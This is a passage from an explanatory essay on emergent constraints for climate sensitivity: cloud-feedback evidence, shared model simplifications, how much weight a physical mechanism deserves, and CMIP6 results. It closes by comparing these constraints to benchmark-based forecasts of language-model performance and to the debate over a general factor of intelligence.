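Vogel and colleagues then examined ten climate models. Only one had a clear positive correlation between mixing and cloud fraction, and its relation between cloud fraction and humidity was unrealistic. In most models, cloud fraction depended too much on humidity and too little on mixing. The four models with the strongest trade-cumulus feedbacks all had a negative or very weak correlation between mixing and cloud fraction. Even in models where cloud fraction fell as mixing increased, humidity didn't fall much, so the hypothesis doesn't describe those models very well either.

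Vogel and colleagues concluded that the data refute the hypothesis and make a strong trade-cumulus feedback implausible. This seems right for the way these clouds vary now, but somewhat too strong for their response to warming. The campaign recorded changes over hours and days in one region and one season. W also averaged nearly zero, so it could hide the drying effect of E from day to day without preventing a lasting increase in drying. The researchers defend their conclusion by pointing out that the relations in the models were similar over three hours and over a month. That is useful evidence, but a month is much shorter than a century. Satellite data and detailed cloud simulations also point towards a weak feedback.

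### Which constraints lose support

The result most weakens the case for Sherwood S, which measures small-scale mixing, and for the combined Sherwood index. It also weakens the case for Sherwood D, which measures mixing by larger circulations, because the explanation for Sherwood D relies on the same drying. This objection is weaker, though, because the campaign did not measure Sherwood D's own X. A similar objection applies to Brient Shal, which uses the height of shallow clouds. Vial and colleagues describe that height as closely connected with the strength of mixing.

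The correlations across models remain, and more mixing may still go with a higher ECS in CMIP. But researchers now have much less reason to expect the Earth to follow the same relationship.

The Zhai, Brient Alb and Qu constraints are based on how clouds respond to sea surface temperature and don't depend on mixing to dry the clouds out. Zhai also covers a different region from the campaign, which flew at about 13°N. Lewis (2018), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity in global climate models, Part 3*, gives Zhai's region as the oceans between 20 and 40 degrees latitude where air sinks. The explanations for these constraints therefore still stand, although a weak trade-cumulus feedback makes the high ECS they imply somewhat harder to accept. Caldwell and colleagues judged four constraints credible. The campaign leaves two of them, Zhai and Brient Alb, largely unaffected, and those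 two share one mechanism.

Later work supports some of Vogel's account and complicates the rest. Galewsky and Los (2025), in *Mesoscale modulation of marine boundary layer water vapor isotopologues during EUREC4A*, used measurements of heavy hydrogen in water vapour taken on one of the campaign's ships. Vapour from above the lowest layer contains less heavy hydrogen than vapour that recently evaporated from the sea, so the measurements help show where the moisture came from. Across 56 flight circles, about 0.7 millimetres per second of upward motion offset the effect of 1 millimetre per second of E on the heavy hydrogen.

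Upward motion had much less effect on the total amount of vapour near the surface. By the same calculation, it would take more than 4 millimetres per second of upward motion to offset the drying from 1 millimetre per second of E. This suggests that these circulations change where the moisture near the surface comes from more than how much of it there is. The calculation doesn't contradict Vogel's result, which concerned relative humidity at the base of the clouds.

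The response to warming is still unresolved. *Imposed mesoscale moisture heterogeneity enhances shortwave cloud radiative effects in large-eddy simulations* (2026) describes simulations detailed enough to represent the larger motions within clouds. Adding moist and dry patches to a uniform trade-wind region changed how much sunlight the clouds reflected, mainly by changing the amount of layered cloud. Warming could therefore alter the feedback if it changes the patches that winds carry into the trades.

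That possibility also makes it harder to follow Klein and Hall's advice to collect many narrow constraints. Researchers usually add up the feedbacks from different cloud types as if each type responded separately. If one region's moisture affects another region's clouds, they also need to know how the regions interact.

### Simplifications that every model shares

All ten models that Vogel and colleagues examined underestimated the variation in W, because they leave out small circulations that produce it. Sanderson and colleagues explain how a shared omission like this can make an emergent relationship look better than it is.

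Suppose X = g(p) and Y = h(p, s), where p differs between models and s represents something that every model leaves out or sets to the same value. Because only p varies within the ensemble, the models fall on a single curve. If s is different in the real world, the Earth may lie far from that curve. Adding more models that treat s the same way won't reveal the problem.

The one-layer and two-layer ocean models described earlier provide a demonstration. The two-layer model is

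C dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T₀)

C₀ dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀),

where T₀ is the warming of the deep ocean and C₀ its heat capacity. The number γ controls how fast heat passes between the layers, and ε adjusts how strongly this exchange affects the surface. Setting γ to zero turns the first equation into the one-layer model, so the one-layer ensemble is what researchers would have if every model left out the deep ocean.

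After the heating levels off at about 7 watts per square metre, the one-layer models settle at a warming of about 7/λ. In the two-layer models, the warming at year 280 also depends on C₀, γ and ε.

Besides using early warming as the predictor, Sanderson and colleagues tried λ itself, as if the feedbacks had been measured directly. In the one-layer models, λ predicted the warming at years 140 and 280 almost perfectly, but in the two-layer models the relation was weak. They also tried a measure of temperature fluctuations similar to Cox's Ψ. It worked well at both dates in the one-layer models, but in the two-layer models it worked less well at year 140 and hardly at all at year 280.

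The failure of λ matters especially to anyone who relies on a verified mechanism, because feedbacks do affect warming in both sets of models. Someone could verify this in every one-layer model and still not discover that the ocean is missing.

A strong relation can be a sign that the models are too similar. If they all use the same formula with different parameter values, a multi-model ensemble is in effect a perturbed-parameter ensemble, and relations between X and Y are easy to find. Klocke and colleagues could check their ECHAM5 relation against CMIP3, but there is no broader collection of models for checking a relation found in CMIP, so researchers have to compare the shared formula with measurements, as they did near Barbados, or with more detailed models of the process.

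Some constraints are less vulnerable because X and Y are the same quantity at different times, so an error in the models may affect both in much the same way. One such constraint uses each model's present carbon dioxide concentration to predict its future concentration. Even then, a process might become important only later. For example, soil nitrogen limits plant growth, which could reduce how much carbon the land absorbs in future. Only one CMIP5 model included this limit. More CMIP6 models include it, so Sanderson and colleagues suggest repeating the test with them.

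The risk is greater when researchers use short-term fluctuations to predict a long-term response. For example, the constraint on tropical land carbon relies on how carbon dioxide growth follows tropical temperature from year to year. The models behind this constraint share similar soil formulas, and simulations with more detailed soil layers and microbes suggest that the CMIP models may cover too narrow a range of future changes in soil carbon.

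## How much weight a mechanism deserves

Verifying a mechanism is slow. According to Hall and colleagues, by 2019 researchers had worked out why the models differ in X for only two constraints, those on snow and rainfall. But they can recheck many published correlations at once with each new round of CMIP. If the main benefit of a mechanism were protection against chance correlations, waiting for new models might be an easier way to get it.

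### What a mechanism adds to a correlation

A mechanism can make a relation more credible before anyone looks at the data. Most of the thousands of quantities in a climate model's output have no lasting connection with ECS, so one picked at random probably won't have one. A quantity that researchers pick because the physics suggests a link is more likely to.

A mechanism also helps with extrapolation. Y lies in conditions that nobody has observed, and a line fitted to models doesn't show where it will stop applying. The snow mechanism gives some idea of where. Warming lowers the albedo of northern land mostly by removing snow, so the effect has to fade in any region with no April snow left to lose.

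Finally, a mechanism can expose models that match the observations through errors that cancel. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, use recent warming to estimate the transient climate response (TCR), the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Their relation comes from simple models like the one-layer and two-layer oceans:

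TCR = (Q_2x/ΔQ) ΔT,

where ΔT is the warming over the chosen period and ΔQ is the increase in heating that caused it. Suppose Q_2x is 4 watts per square metre and two models have both warmed by 1 degree. In one of them, aerosols cancelled much of the heating from greenhouse gases, so ΔQ was only 2 and the TCR is 2 degrees. In the other, ΔQ was 3 and the TCR is 1.3 degrees. Both models match the observed warming, but they can't both be right about the future.

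Like Tokarska, Boardman and colleagues reduce this problem by using only recent decades. They start in 1975 and estimate a TCR of 1.81 degrees, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33. They write that a relation should "ideally" have a theory behind it, a softer rule than Klein and Hall's.

Philosophers of medicine have argued over a similar requirement. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, observe that the health sciences support causal claims with both evidence of a physical mechanism and evidence of a correlation between cause and effect. The Russo-Williamson thesis is that establishing a causal claim normally takes both. The thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine, which generally trusts controlled trials far more than reasoning about mechanisms.

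Medical history has examples that support both sides. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna clinic by making doctors disinfect their hands, although he had no explanation that most of his colleagues would accept. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The mechanism was plausible and the drugs did suppress the heartbeats, but in a large trial, patients who took them died more often than those who took a placebo.

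Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous and that only two weaker versions of it are worth supporting. One ambiguity is whether "mechanistic evidence" means a special type of evidence or any evidence about a mechanism. Webb's experiment with the convection schemes, for example, compares runs with and without a process, much as a trial compares patients with and without a drug, but it still provides evidence about a mechanism. Illari also asks which mechanism we need evidence of, and how much evidence we need. Climate scientists face the second question when they decide whether a plausible mechanism is enough or must also be verified.

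Other critics think that either kind of evidence can be enough by itself. *Etiological Explanations* surveys critics including Alex Broadbent, who defends the usefulness of causal knowledge without a mechanism. This position is easier to hold in medicine than in climate science, because a good trial shows that a drug works in people, whereas nobody can run a trial on the future climate. But an emergent constraint requires less than a medical claim does, because X doesn't have to cause Y. A third factor can drive both, provided it does so on the Earth as well as in the models.

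### An invented example

Some arithmetic helps to show how much a mechanism should change our minds. Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate predictors of ECS and that 50 of them, or 5%, have a real relation to it. "Real" here means only that the relation isn't a coincidence. A significance test detects 80% of the real relations and wrongly passes 5% of the spurious ones. The researchers can then subject the relations that pass to one further check:

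| Evidence | Real relations left | Spurious relations left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Significant correlation | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Significant correlation and a plausible story | 38 | 38 | 50% |
| Significant correlation and a passed verification test | 32 | 4.75 | 87% |
| Significant correlation in two independent ensembles | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |

The table assumes that researchers can find a plausible story for 95% of the real relations and 80% of the spurious ones. It also assumes that 80% of the real relations and 10% of the spurious ones pass the verification test. The calculation is Bayes' theorem in its simplest form:

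new odds = old odds × (pass rate among real relations / pass rate among spurious ones).

That ratio is 16 for the correlation and 8 for the verification test, but only 1.2 for the plausible story. The story hardly changes the odds because researchers could have told one about almost anything.

These numbers are invented, and the most important is the 80% of spurious relations for which researchers could find a plausible story. If that share were only 20%, having a plausible story would raise the probability that a relation is real from 46% to 80%. So the value of a merely plausible mechanism depends largely on how easily climate scientists can think of explanations for spurious relations.

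An explanation is more valuable when it comes before the correlation, because it changes which candidates get tested. Suppose researchers use the physics to draw up a shorter list on which 30% of the candidates are real. A significant correlation alone then gives a candidate an 87% probability of being real, the same as the verification test in the table. Hall and Qu had roughly this advantage when they chose their snow predictor by analogy with the spring melt.

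The last row of the table assumes that the two ensembles are independent, which successive rounds of CMIP are not. Even a perfect test of this kind can't rule out tuning or a shared simplification. None of the percentages in the table is therefore the probability that the Earth follows the relation. To judge that probability, researchers need to know which process to compare with nature, so waiting for new models can't replace finding the mechanism.

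### The case for testing predictions instead

Nowack and Watson-Parris think that explanations are easy to find, because the parts of the climate are so closely coupled that physical processes connect many pairs of quantities. Scientists who search long enough will find some strong correlations, and real mechanisms will probably explain many of these at least in part. But the mechanism may not account for how strong the correlation is. Researchers naturally concentrate on the constraints that perform best, and Nowack and Watson-Parris expect these to fit the existing models too closely even when the physics is plausible.

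They also complain that the link between X and Y is indirect, so modellers could correct X without improving the projection. They add that X is usually a single number, which is unlikely to capture everything that makes models disagree about something as complicated as ECS.

Nowack and Watson-Parris compare this with a familiar problem in machine learning, where a program that fits its training data well may do badly on new data. Machine learning researchers therefore judge a fitted relation by its predictions for data they kept out of the fitting. Nowack and Watson-Parris want climate scientists to do the same, in addition to asking whether a relation makes physical sense.

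The method they recommend is controlling factor analysis. It replaces the single number X with a set of conditions that vary over time, such as sea temperature and humidity, and it works as follows:

1. Researchers choose conditions that should control the quantity of interest, y.
2. They take one climate model's simulation of recent decades and fit y(t) ≈ f(X(t); θ), where the numbers θ describe how sensitive y is to each condition. They check the fit on years they left out.
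3. They take the changes in those conditions that the same model simulates under strong warming, put them into f, and compare the predicted change in y with the change the model actually simulates. They repeat this for every model.
4. If the predictions are good, they fit f to real observations and put each model's simulated changes in conditions into that version. They then widen the resulting range to allow for the errors they found in step 3.

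Suppose that in one model's simulation of recent decades, the clouds over a patch of ocean reflect 2 watts per square metre less for each degree of sea warming, and 3 more for each unit increase in the stability of the air. Under strong warming, the sea there warms by 4 degrees and stability rises by one unit. The method predicts a change of −8 + 3, or −5 watts per square metre, which researchers can compare with the change the model simulates. If satellites show that real clouds reflect only 1.5 watts per square metre less per degree, with the same response to stability, the corrected projection is −6 + 3, or −3 watts per square metre.

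An emergent constraint gets one point from each model, so researchers fit it to 10 to 60 points. Here, each model supplies decades of monthly data, and the fit doesn't use the model's simulated future. The comparison in step 3 also tests whether a relation seen from month to month still holds after a large warming, which directly answers one of Klein and Hall's questions.

In 2021 Paulo Ceppi and Peer Nowack applied the method to clouds over the whole globe. They predicted the clouds' effect on radiation at each location from conditions across a surrounding area of 105 degrees of longitude by 55 degrees of latitude. Because this gave them so many inputs, they used ridge regression, a form of linear fitting that keeps the sensitivities small unless the data strongly support larger ones. Across 52 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6, the predicted and actual global cloud feedbacks had a correlation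 of 0.87. By the arithmetic given earlier, that correlation still leaves an error of about half the models' original spread.

Another application concerned water vapour in the stratosphere, the layer above the one where weather happens. When carbon dioxide quadruples, this vapour barely changes in some models and more than triples in others. Nowack and other colleagues predicted the change from temperatures near the boundary between the two layers. A linear fit increasingly underestimated the largest changes, and the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.80. Fitting the logarithm of the vapour raised the correlation to 0.90.

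They used the logarithm because the amount of vapour air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature. Without that physical reason, they might have tried a dozen formulas and kept whichever worked best in the warming simulations, which would have made the test much weaker.

Physical knowledge also guides the choice of conditions. Ceppi and Nowack used five sets of conditions to explain past variations in cloud. For the response to warming, they kept only surface temperature and a measure of how stable the lower atmosphere is, because these drive most of the long-term change. Nowack and Watson-Parris call expert knowledge pivotal to this choice. They argue that the choice takes a smaller leap of faith than an emergent constraint does, because it is easier to explain why sea temperature affects the clouds above it than why, for example, rainfall in the southeast Pacific should predict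 ECS.

Nowack and Watson-Parris acknowledge two limits of the method. It corrects the models' estimates of how strongly clouds respond to their surroundings, but not the models' disagreement about how those surroundings will change. Also, researchers can run step 3 only in climate models, so it can't reveal a process that every model lacks.

Their main criticism seems right, since a plausible explanation found afterwards is weak evidence. But controlling factor analysis still relies on mechanisms. It breaks a large claim about ECS into smaller physical claims and tests how well they work together.

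### How the credible constraints did in CMIP6

If checking a mechanism is worthwhile, constraints that passed the check should hold up better in new models. The 11 constraints that Schlund and colleagues tested in CMIP6 include three of the four that Caldwell and colleagues had already judged credible, all except Brient Shal. The table gives r², the share of the variance in ECS that each predictor accounts for:

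| Constraint | Earlier verdict | r² in CMIP5 | r² in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brient Alb | Credible | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Sherwood D | Credible | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Zhai | Credible | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Sherwood LTMI | Not credible | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Sherwood S | Not credible | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Cox | Ambiguous | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Lipat | Ambiguous | 0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Volodin | Untestable | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Tian (double ITCZ) | Untestable | 0.33 | Below 0.01 |
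| Su | Untestable | 0.08 | 0.05, with the sign reversed |
| Tian (humidity over the tropical Pacific) | Not assessed | 0.24 | 0.06 |

On average, the credible constraints went from 0.24 to 0.26, while the other eight fell from 0.26 to 0.07. The requirement's apparent success is entirely due to Zhai. The other two credible constraints fell from an average of 0.33 to about 0.08, much like the rest.

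Eleven constraints are too few to settle whether credible constraints hold up better than the others. In CMIP6, two of the three credible constraints and three of the other eight were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the "credible" labels had been assigned at random, at least two of the three would have gone to significant constraints 42% of the time. Even if Sherwood D had also been significant, all three labels would have gone to significant constraints 12% of the time by chance. These calculations also treat the constraints as independent, although several measure closely related things.

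Zhai's result is hard to interpret. Its r² in CMIP5 was 0.05 across 26 models, but rose to 0.38 when Schlund and colleagues used only the 15 models that were in the original study. They had expected a constraint to do better in the models its discoverers knew about, and called the performance of Zhai's constraint in CMIP6 surprising.

The CMIP6 result also depends on which models took part. Schlund and colleagues had values of Zhai's predictor for 26 CMIP6 models. The six with the highest ECS also have the six strongest cloud responses, which accounts for much of the correlation. Four of those six are closely related to the American model CESM, and the other two to the British model HadGEM3. Recalculating from the published values with only one model from each group lowers r² from 0.62 to roughly 0.4. That is still the best result in the table, but it is much less remarkable.

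The other constraints may have sound mechanisms despite their poor results. In CMIP5, subtropical low clouds caused most of the spread in cloud feedback across models. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean contribute much more to the high values of ECS, possibly because some models now represent those clouds better. A predictor could therefore follow subtropical clouds as well as before and still lose its correlation with ECS. To test this, researchers would need to compare each predictor with the particular feedback it is supposed to follow. Schlund and colleagues make the related argument that such constraints work for ECS only while the same process dominates the spread.

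The Volodin constraint is a difficult case for anyone who requires a mechanism. Caldwell and colleagues call its logic dubious, yet it has held up in two rounds of models that Volodin had never seen. By the standards of the invented example, that should count for a lot. But with an r² of 0.18, even a perfect measurement would leave about 91% of the spread in ECS, so trusting the relation wouldn't narrow the projection much.

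Outside this group of 11, the record of well-explained constraints is better. The snow relation has held in three rounds of CMIP. Tokarska's relation between recent warming and the transient climate response gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6. In both cases the explanation came first, but X and Y are also much the same quantity on different timescales, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the mechanism and how much to an easier target.

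### Turning confidence into a wider range

Researchers usually describe their trust in a mechanism in words and then calculate a range for Y as if they had no doubts about the mechanism. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, propose a way to include such doubts in the calculation.

Williamson and Sansom give the Earth its own intercept, slope and scatter, which are centred on the models' values but may differ from them. The usual method is the special case that allows no difference, so it assumes that the Earth follows the line fitted to the models. Williamson and Sansom argue that anyone who accepts that the models lack even one relevant process should not use that special case.

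The Earth supplies only one point, so it may not be obvious what the Earth's own line means. Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining that modelling centres keep improving their models and that researchers refit the line to each new generation. The Earth's line is the one they would eventually reach.

Researchers then state how confident they are in the physical argument, using the IPCC's vocabulary. "Virtually certain" means 99%, "very likely" 90% and "likely" 66%. Williamson and Sansom take half of the remaining probability as the chance that the Earth's slope has the opposite sign from the models' slope. At 90% confidence, for example, that chance is 5%. In a normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the average, so the standard deviation of the Earth's slope has to be

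estimated slope / 1.64.

For the Cox constraint, the estimated slope is about 12.1, so the standard deviation is 7.3. The ordinary calculation gives 2.6, because it covers only the uncertainty from having a small number of models. Similar reasoning sets the uncertainty in the intercept. If the slope were zero, X would be uninformative, and the best estimate of ECS would return to what people believed beforehand, which Williamson and Sansom take to be 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5.

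They left it to physicists to decide how much confidence the Cox constraint deserves, and calculated the result for several levels:

| Confidence in the physics | Chance that the slope has the wrong sign | 66% range for ECS (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, no added doubt | Almost zero | 2.20 to 3.38 |
| Virtually certain | 0.5% | 2.19 to 3.43 |
| Very likely | 5% | 2.09 to 3.53 |
| Likely | 17% | 1.81 to 3.79 |
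| Coin flip | 25% | 1.56 to 4.05 |

Moderate doubts change the 66% range only slightly. Compared with the usual method, rating the relation "very likely" makes the range about a fifth wider, and rating it "likely" makes it about two-thirds wider. The effect on extreme values is greater. At "likely", the 95% range runs from 0.2 to 5.35 degrees, which excludes very little. The relation later weakened greatly in CMIP6, so a rating of "virtually certain" would have been too generous.

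Lower confidence widens the method's range but leaves its centre where it was, which is hard to accept. This makes little difference for the Cox constraint, whose central estimate of 2.8 degrees is close to the starting value of 3. But for Sherwood's combined mixing index, the 66% range widens from 3.59–5.02 degrees with the usual method to 2.61–6.04 when confidence is set at "likely", with both ranges centred on about 4.3. Someone who doubts that mixing dries out clouds, perhaps because of the measurements near Barbados, has no reason to keep 4.3 as the best estimate. A simple alternative is to average the estimates with and without the mechanism, weighted by the probability that the mechanism is right. If that probability is 50% and the best estimate without the mechanism is 3 degrees, the combined estimate is about 3.65.

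Williamson and Sansom point out that even the coin-flip setting lets the observation determine the central estimate, and they conclude that nobody should apply the method to a correlation found by searching the data. A search can turn up strong correlations even among random numbers. Giving one of these a low confidence level would still treat it as evidence, when it should have no influence.

### Deciding before the mechanism is known

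Governments can't always wait for researchers to verify a mechanism. The IPCC faced this problem with Arctic sea ice in its Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013. It wanted to say when the Arctic Ocean would first be nearly free of ice in September, when the ice reaches its yearly minimum, but the CMIP5 models gave widely different dates.

Earlier studies of CMIP3 had found that the date was related to the state of the ice in the recent past, and the IPCC found similar relations in CMIP5. The four predictors were the ice's average extent, its volume, the size of its seasonal cycle and its recent trend. The models as a group were biased in all four. In CMIP3, for example, most models had lost September ice more slowly than the real Arctic. Together, the relations mostly pointed to an earlier date than the models' average.

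The authors based their projection on the models that simulated the four predictors most realistically. They concluded that a nearly ice-free September before the middle of the century was "likely" under high emissions. That was about two decades earlier than the average of all the CMIP5 models.

Hall and colleagues want mechanisms verified before anyone treats a constraint as confirmed, yet they defend this decision. They admit that the mechanisms behind the four relations were plausible but unanalysed. It was also unclear how the four relations were connected, and there was no objective way to combine them into one range. If all four mostly reflect ice thickness, for instance, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

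They defend this by arguing that understanding a climate process can take decades, and that decisions about cutting emissions and adapting to climate change have to be made during that time. Leaving out a partly confirmed relation would mean ignoring relevant evidence. They would therefore use it, as long as the projection is given with a likelihood that reflects how far the relation has been confirmed. They add that using the plain average could have made the loss of sea ice seem less urgent than it was.

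The point about urgency is the weakest part of this defence. It would justify using an unverified relation when the result is alarming but not when it is reassuring, though the direction of the result doesn't affect the strength of the evidence. A better argument is that nobody had verified a mechanism to justify the plain average either, which gives every model the same weight, including models whose ice was visibly wrong. The word "likely" also allowed up to a one-in-three chance of being wrong, which seems about right for four related predictors with plausible explanations. The IPCC could have made the dependence on unverified relations clearer by giving the date from all the models alongside the date from the selected ones.

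## What a benchmark-based forecast for language models assumes

A developer can use a newly trained language model's benchmark scores to forecast how well it will do on a task that is slow or expensive to test. The procedure is the same as for an emergent constraint. The correlations are often stronger than those climate scientists have found for ECS, and the forecasts have done fairly well on new models, but researchers know much less about why the forecasts work.

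### From a table of scores to a forecast

Language models generally improve when developers train them with more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations. An ordinary scaling law describes this improvement within one family of models, which share a training method but differ in size. Most families have only a few members, though, and a single curve doesn't fit all families because some perform much better than others with the same compute.

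Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way around this. They assumed that all language models draw on the same few capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect existing scores in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families. Their benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things.
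2. Reduce each model's scores to a few principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the scores, the second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.
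3. Check that the components rise with compute within each family, following S = θ log C + ν. S is a component, C is the compute, and θ and ν take different values in each family. For the first component, this line had an r² above 0.9 within families.
4. Fit the target task to the components, using accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

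The forecast does not use step 3. It needs only a model's scores, so the method works even for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

The sigmoid can make steady progress look sudden. If only one component affects a task and accuracy is σ(2S − 3), then as S rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, accuracy rises from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%. Someone who had tested only a weak model and a strong one might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. Researchers have called such abilities "emergent", but this use of the word is unrelated to emergent constraints.

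Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four of these tasks. Normally they fitted the curve to 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and predicted the results of the 30 that used more. This was too easy for two arithmetic tasks, because many of the small models already scored nearly perfectly. For those tasks, they fitted the curve to even smaller models and removed a mathematics benchmark from the predictors, since it might test the same skills. The components predicted performance on all four tasks much better than compute did.

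They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions remained accurate on the four tasks, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model used in the fitting. This is a good out-of-sample test and harder than those many emergent constraints have passed.

### How well newer forecasts do

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced each model to a single number. Their formula is

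score = σ(a(c − d)),

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since the formula puts models and benchmarks on one scale, it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs.

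A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an r² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

A single number still leaves out some differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

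Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and tried to recover the hidden ones. Two factors gave the best predictions, and using more made them worse. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variance in the parts of the score matrix that had no gaps. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because those parts are small. One of them has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

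Their most realistic test covered 27 models, each predicted only from models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. However, the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 30 published scores and ten are known, only about a quarter of the 20 real predictions would have errors smaller than the median over all 30. The 2.6 figure is therefore much too low, while the 4.8 figure is less affected.

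A harder test is whether the factors help predict results on a task not used to extract them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran this test with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. Kearns left out one task at a time and extracted capabilities from the other 18, then fit the missing task using the weaker 80% of results and predicted the strongest 20%.

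Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Principal components, as in Ruan's method, reduced this to 1.47, and Kearns's own method reduced it to 1.16. The difference between these two methods was not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. Both did much better than size alone, so the factors carry information about unfamiliar tasks, at least when the tasks come from the same collection.

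All of these studies predict scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applies a general method for filling in incomplete tables to several sets of benchmark results, and describes the task as completing a matrix of scores. A method can predict missing scores very well without revealing what the scores measure.

### The forecast in climate terms

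The parts of an emergent constraint have fairly close counterparts:

| Part | Climate models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor (X) | A present-day quantity, such as the spring snow-albedo feedback | Benchmark scores, or a few factors extracted from them |
| Predictand (Y) | A future quantity, such as ECS | Performance on another task, often by a newer or larger model |
| Ensemble | The models in a round of CMIP | Existing language models |
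| Measured value of X | Observations of the Earth | The new model's own scores |
| Mechanism | How differences in the models' formulas change X and Y together | How differences in training or design change X and Y together |
| Out-of-sample test | The next round of CMIP | Models released after the fit |

The comparison is weakest for the predictand, Y. Every climate model has a value of ECS, so researchers know both X and Y for every point on the graph. With language models, this is true only if Y is another score. If Y is a capability such as mathematical reasoning, nobody has a value of Y for any model, and no future measurement will provide one. Running a new mathematics test can disprove, within a day, a forecast that a model will score 80% on it. It can't disprove the claim that a score of 80% shows mathematical reasoning, which needs an argument about what produces the scores.

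Another difference is that climate models stand in for the Earth, while a forecast for language models is about a language model itself. Climate scientists have to assume that the Earth follows the line fitted to their models. With language models, there is no separate real world that might contain a process missing from the whole ensemble, but there is also nothing outside the ensemble to calibrate against. Satellites could show that most climate models had too weak a snow-albedo feedback, but there is no comparable instrument that can show whether every language model's score overstates its ability to reason. The closest check is how models perform in actual use, which is still a measure of performance, only on different tasks.

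If developers train the next model in a new way, it may not be exchangeable with the earlier models and may not follow the line. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's study, the newest third of the models were harder to predict from the oldest third than from the middle third. Predictions also got worse when they removed the models whose scores were most similar to those of the model being predicted. A forecast is therefore least reliable for an unusual new model, which may be the kind people most want to forecast.

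Developers also watch X much more closely than climate modellers do. They advertise their benchmark scores and use them to decide what to improve. If they train specifically for the benchmarks in X, a relation fitted to earlier models may no longer hold.

Language-model researchers have a great advantage over climate modellers because they can experiment on the system they care about. They can retrain a language model with some of its data removed, or examine its internal calculations while it answers a question. When they verify a mechanism this way, they have verified it in the system itself. Climate modellers can switch off a convection scheme, but they then have to ask whether the result applies to real clouds. Retraining the largest language models is very expensive, though, and a result from a small model may not apply to a large one.

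### Why a common factor is not a mechanism

In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, all 133 benchmarks contribute to the first factor in the same direction, and stronger models score higher on it. Researchers calculate this factor from the scores, so it summarizes how the scores correlate. Calling it general capability doesn't show that it causes the scores, and a mechanism would still have to explain why they are correlated.

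Psychologists have argued about the same inference for more than a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, now called *g*. In his model, each test score is the sum of this general factor and a factor specific to the test. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Godfrey Thomson had realized by 1914 that the data did not require a general factor.

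An invented example shows why. Suppose that four benchmarks have these correlations across a large group of language models:

| | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Programming | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Translation | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

A model with a single common cause, *g*, fits this table exactly. In the model, each standardized score is a weight times *g*, plus a part that is unrelated to anything else, so the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their weights. The weights are 0.9 for science, 0.8 for mathematics, 0.7 for programming and 0.6 for translation. For example, the correlation between science and mathematics is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

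Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, challenged Spearman's inference from a regular pattern of correlations to a general factor. In the later form of Thomson's theory, which fits the table equally well, each test draws on a sample of many elementary skills, and tests correlate because their samples overlap.

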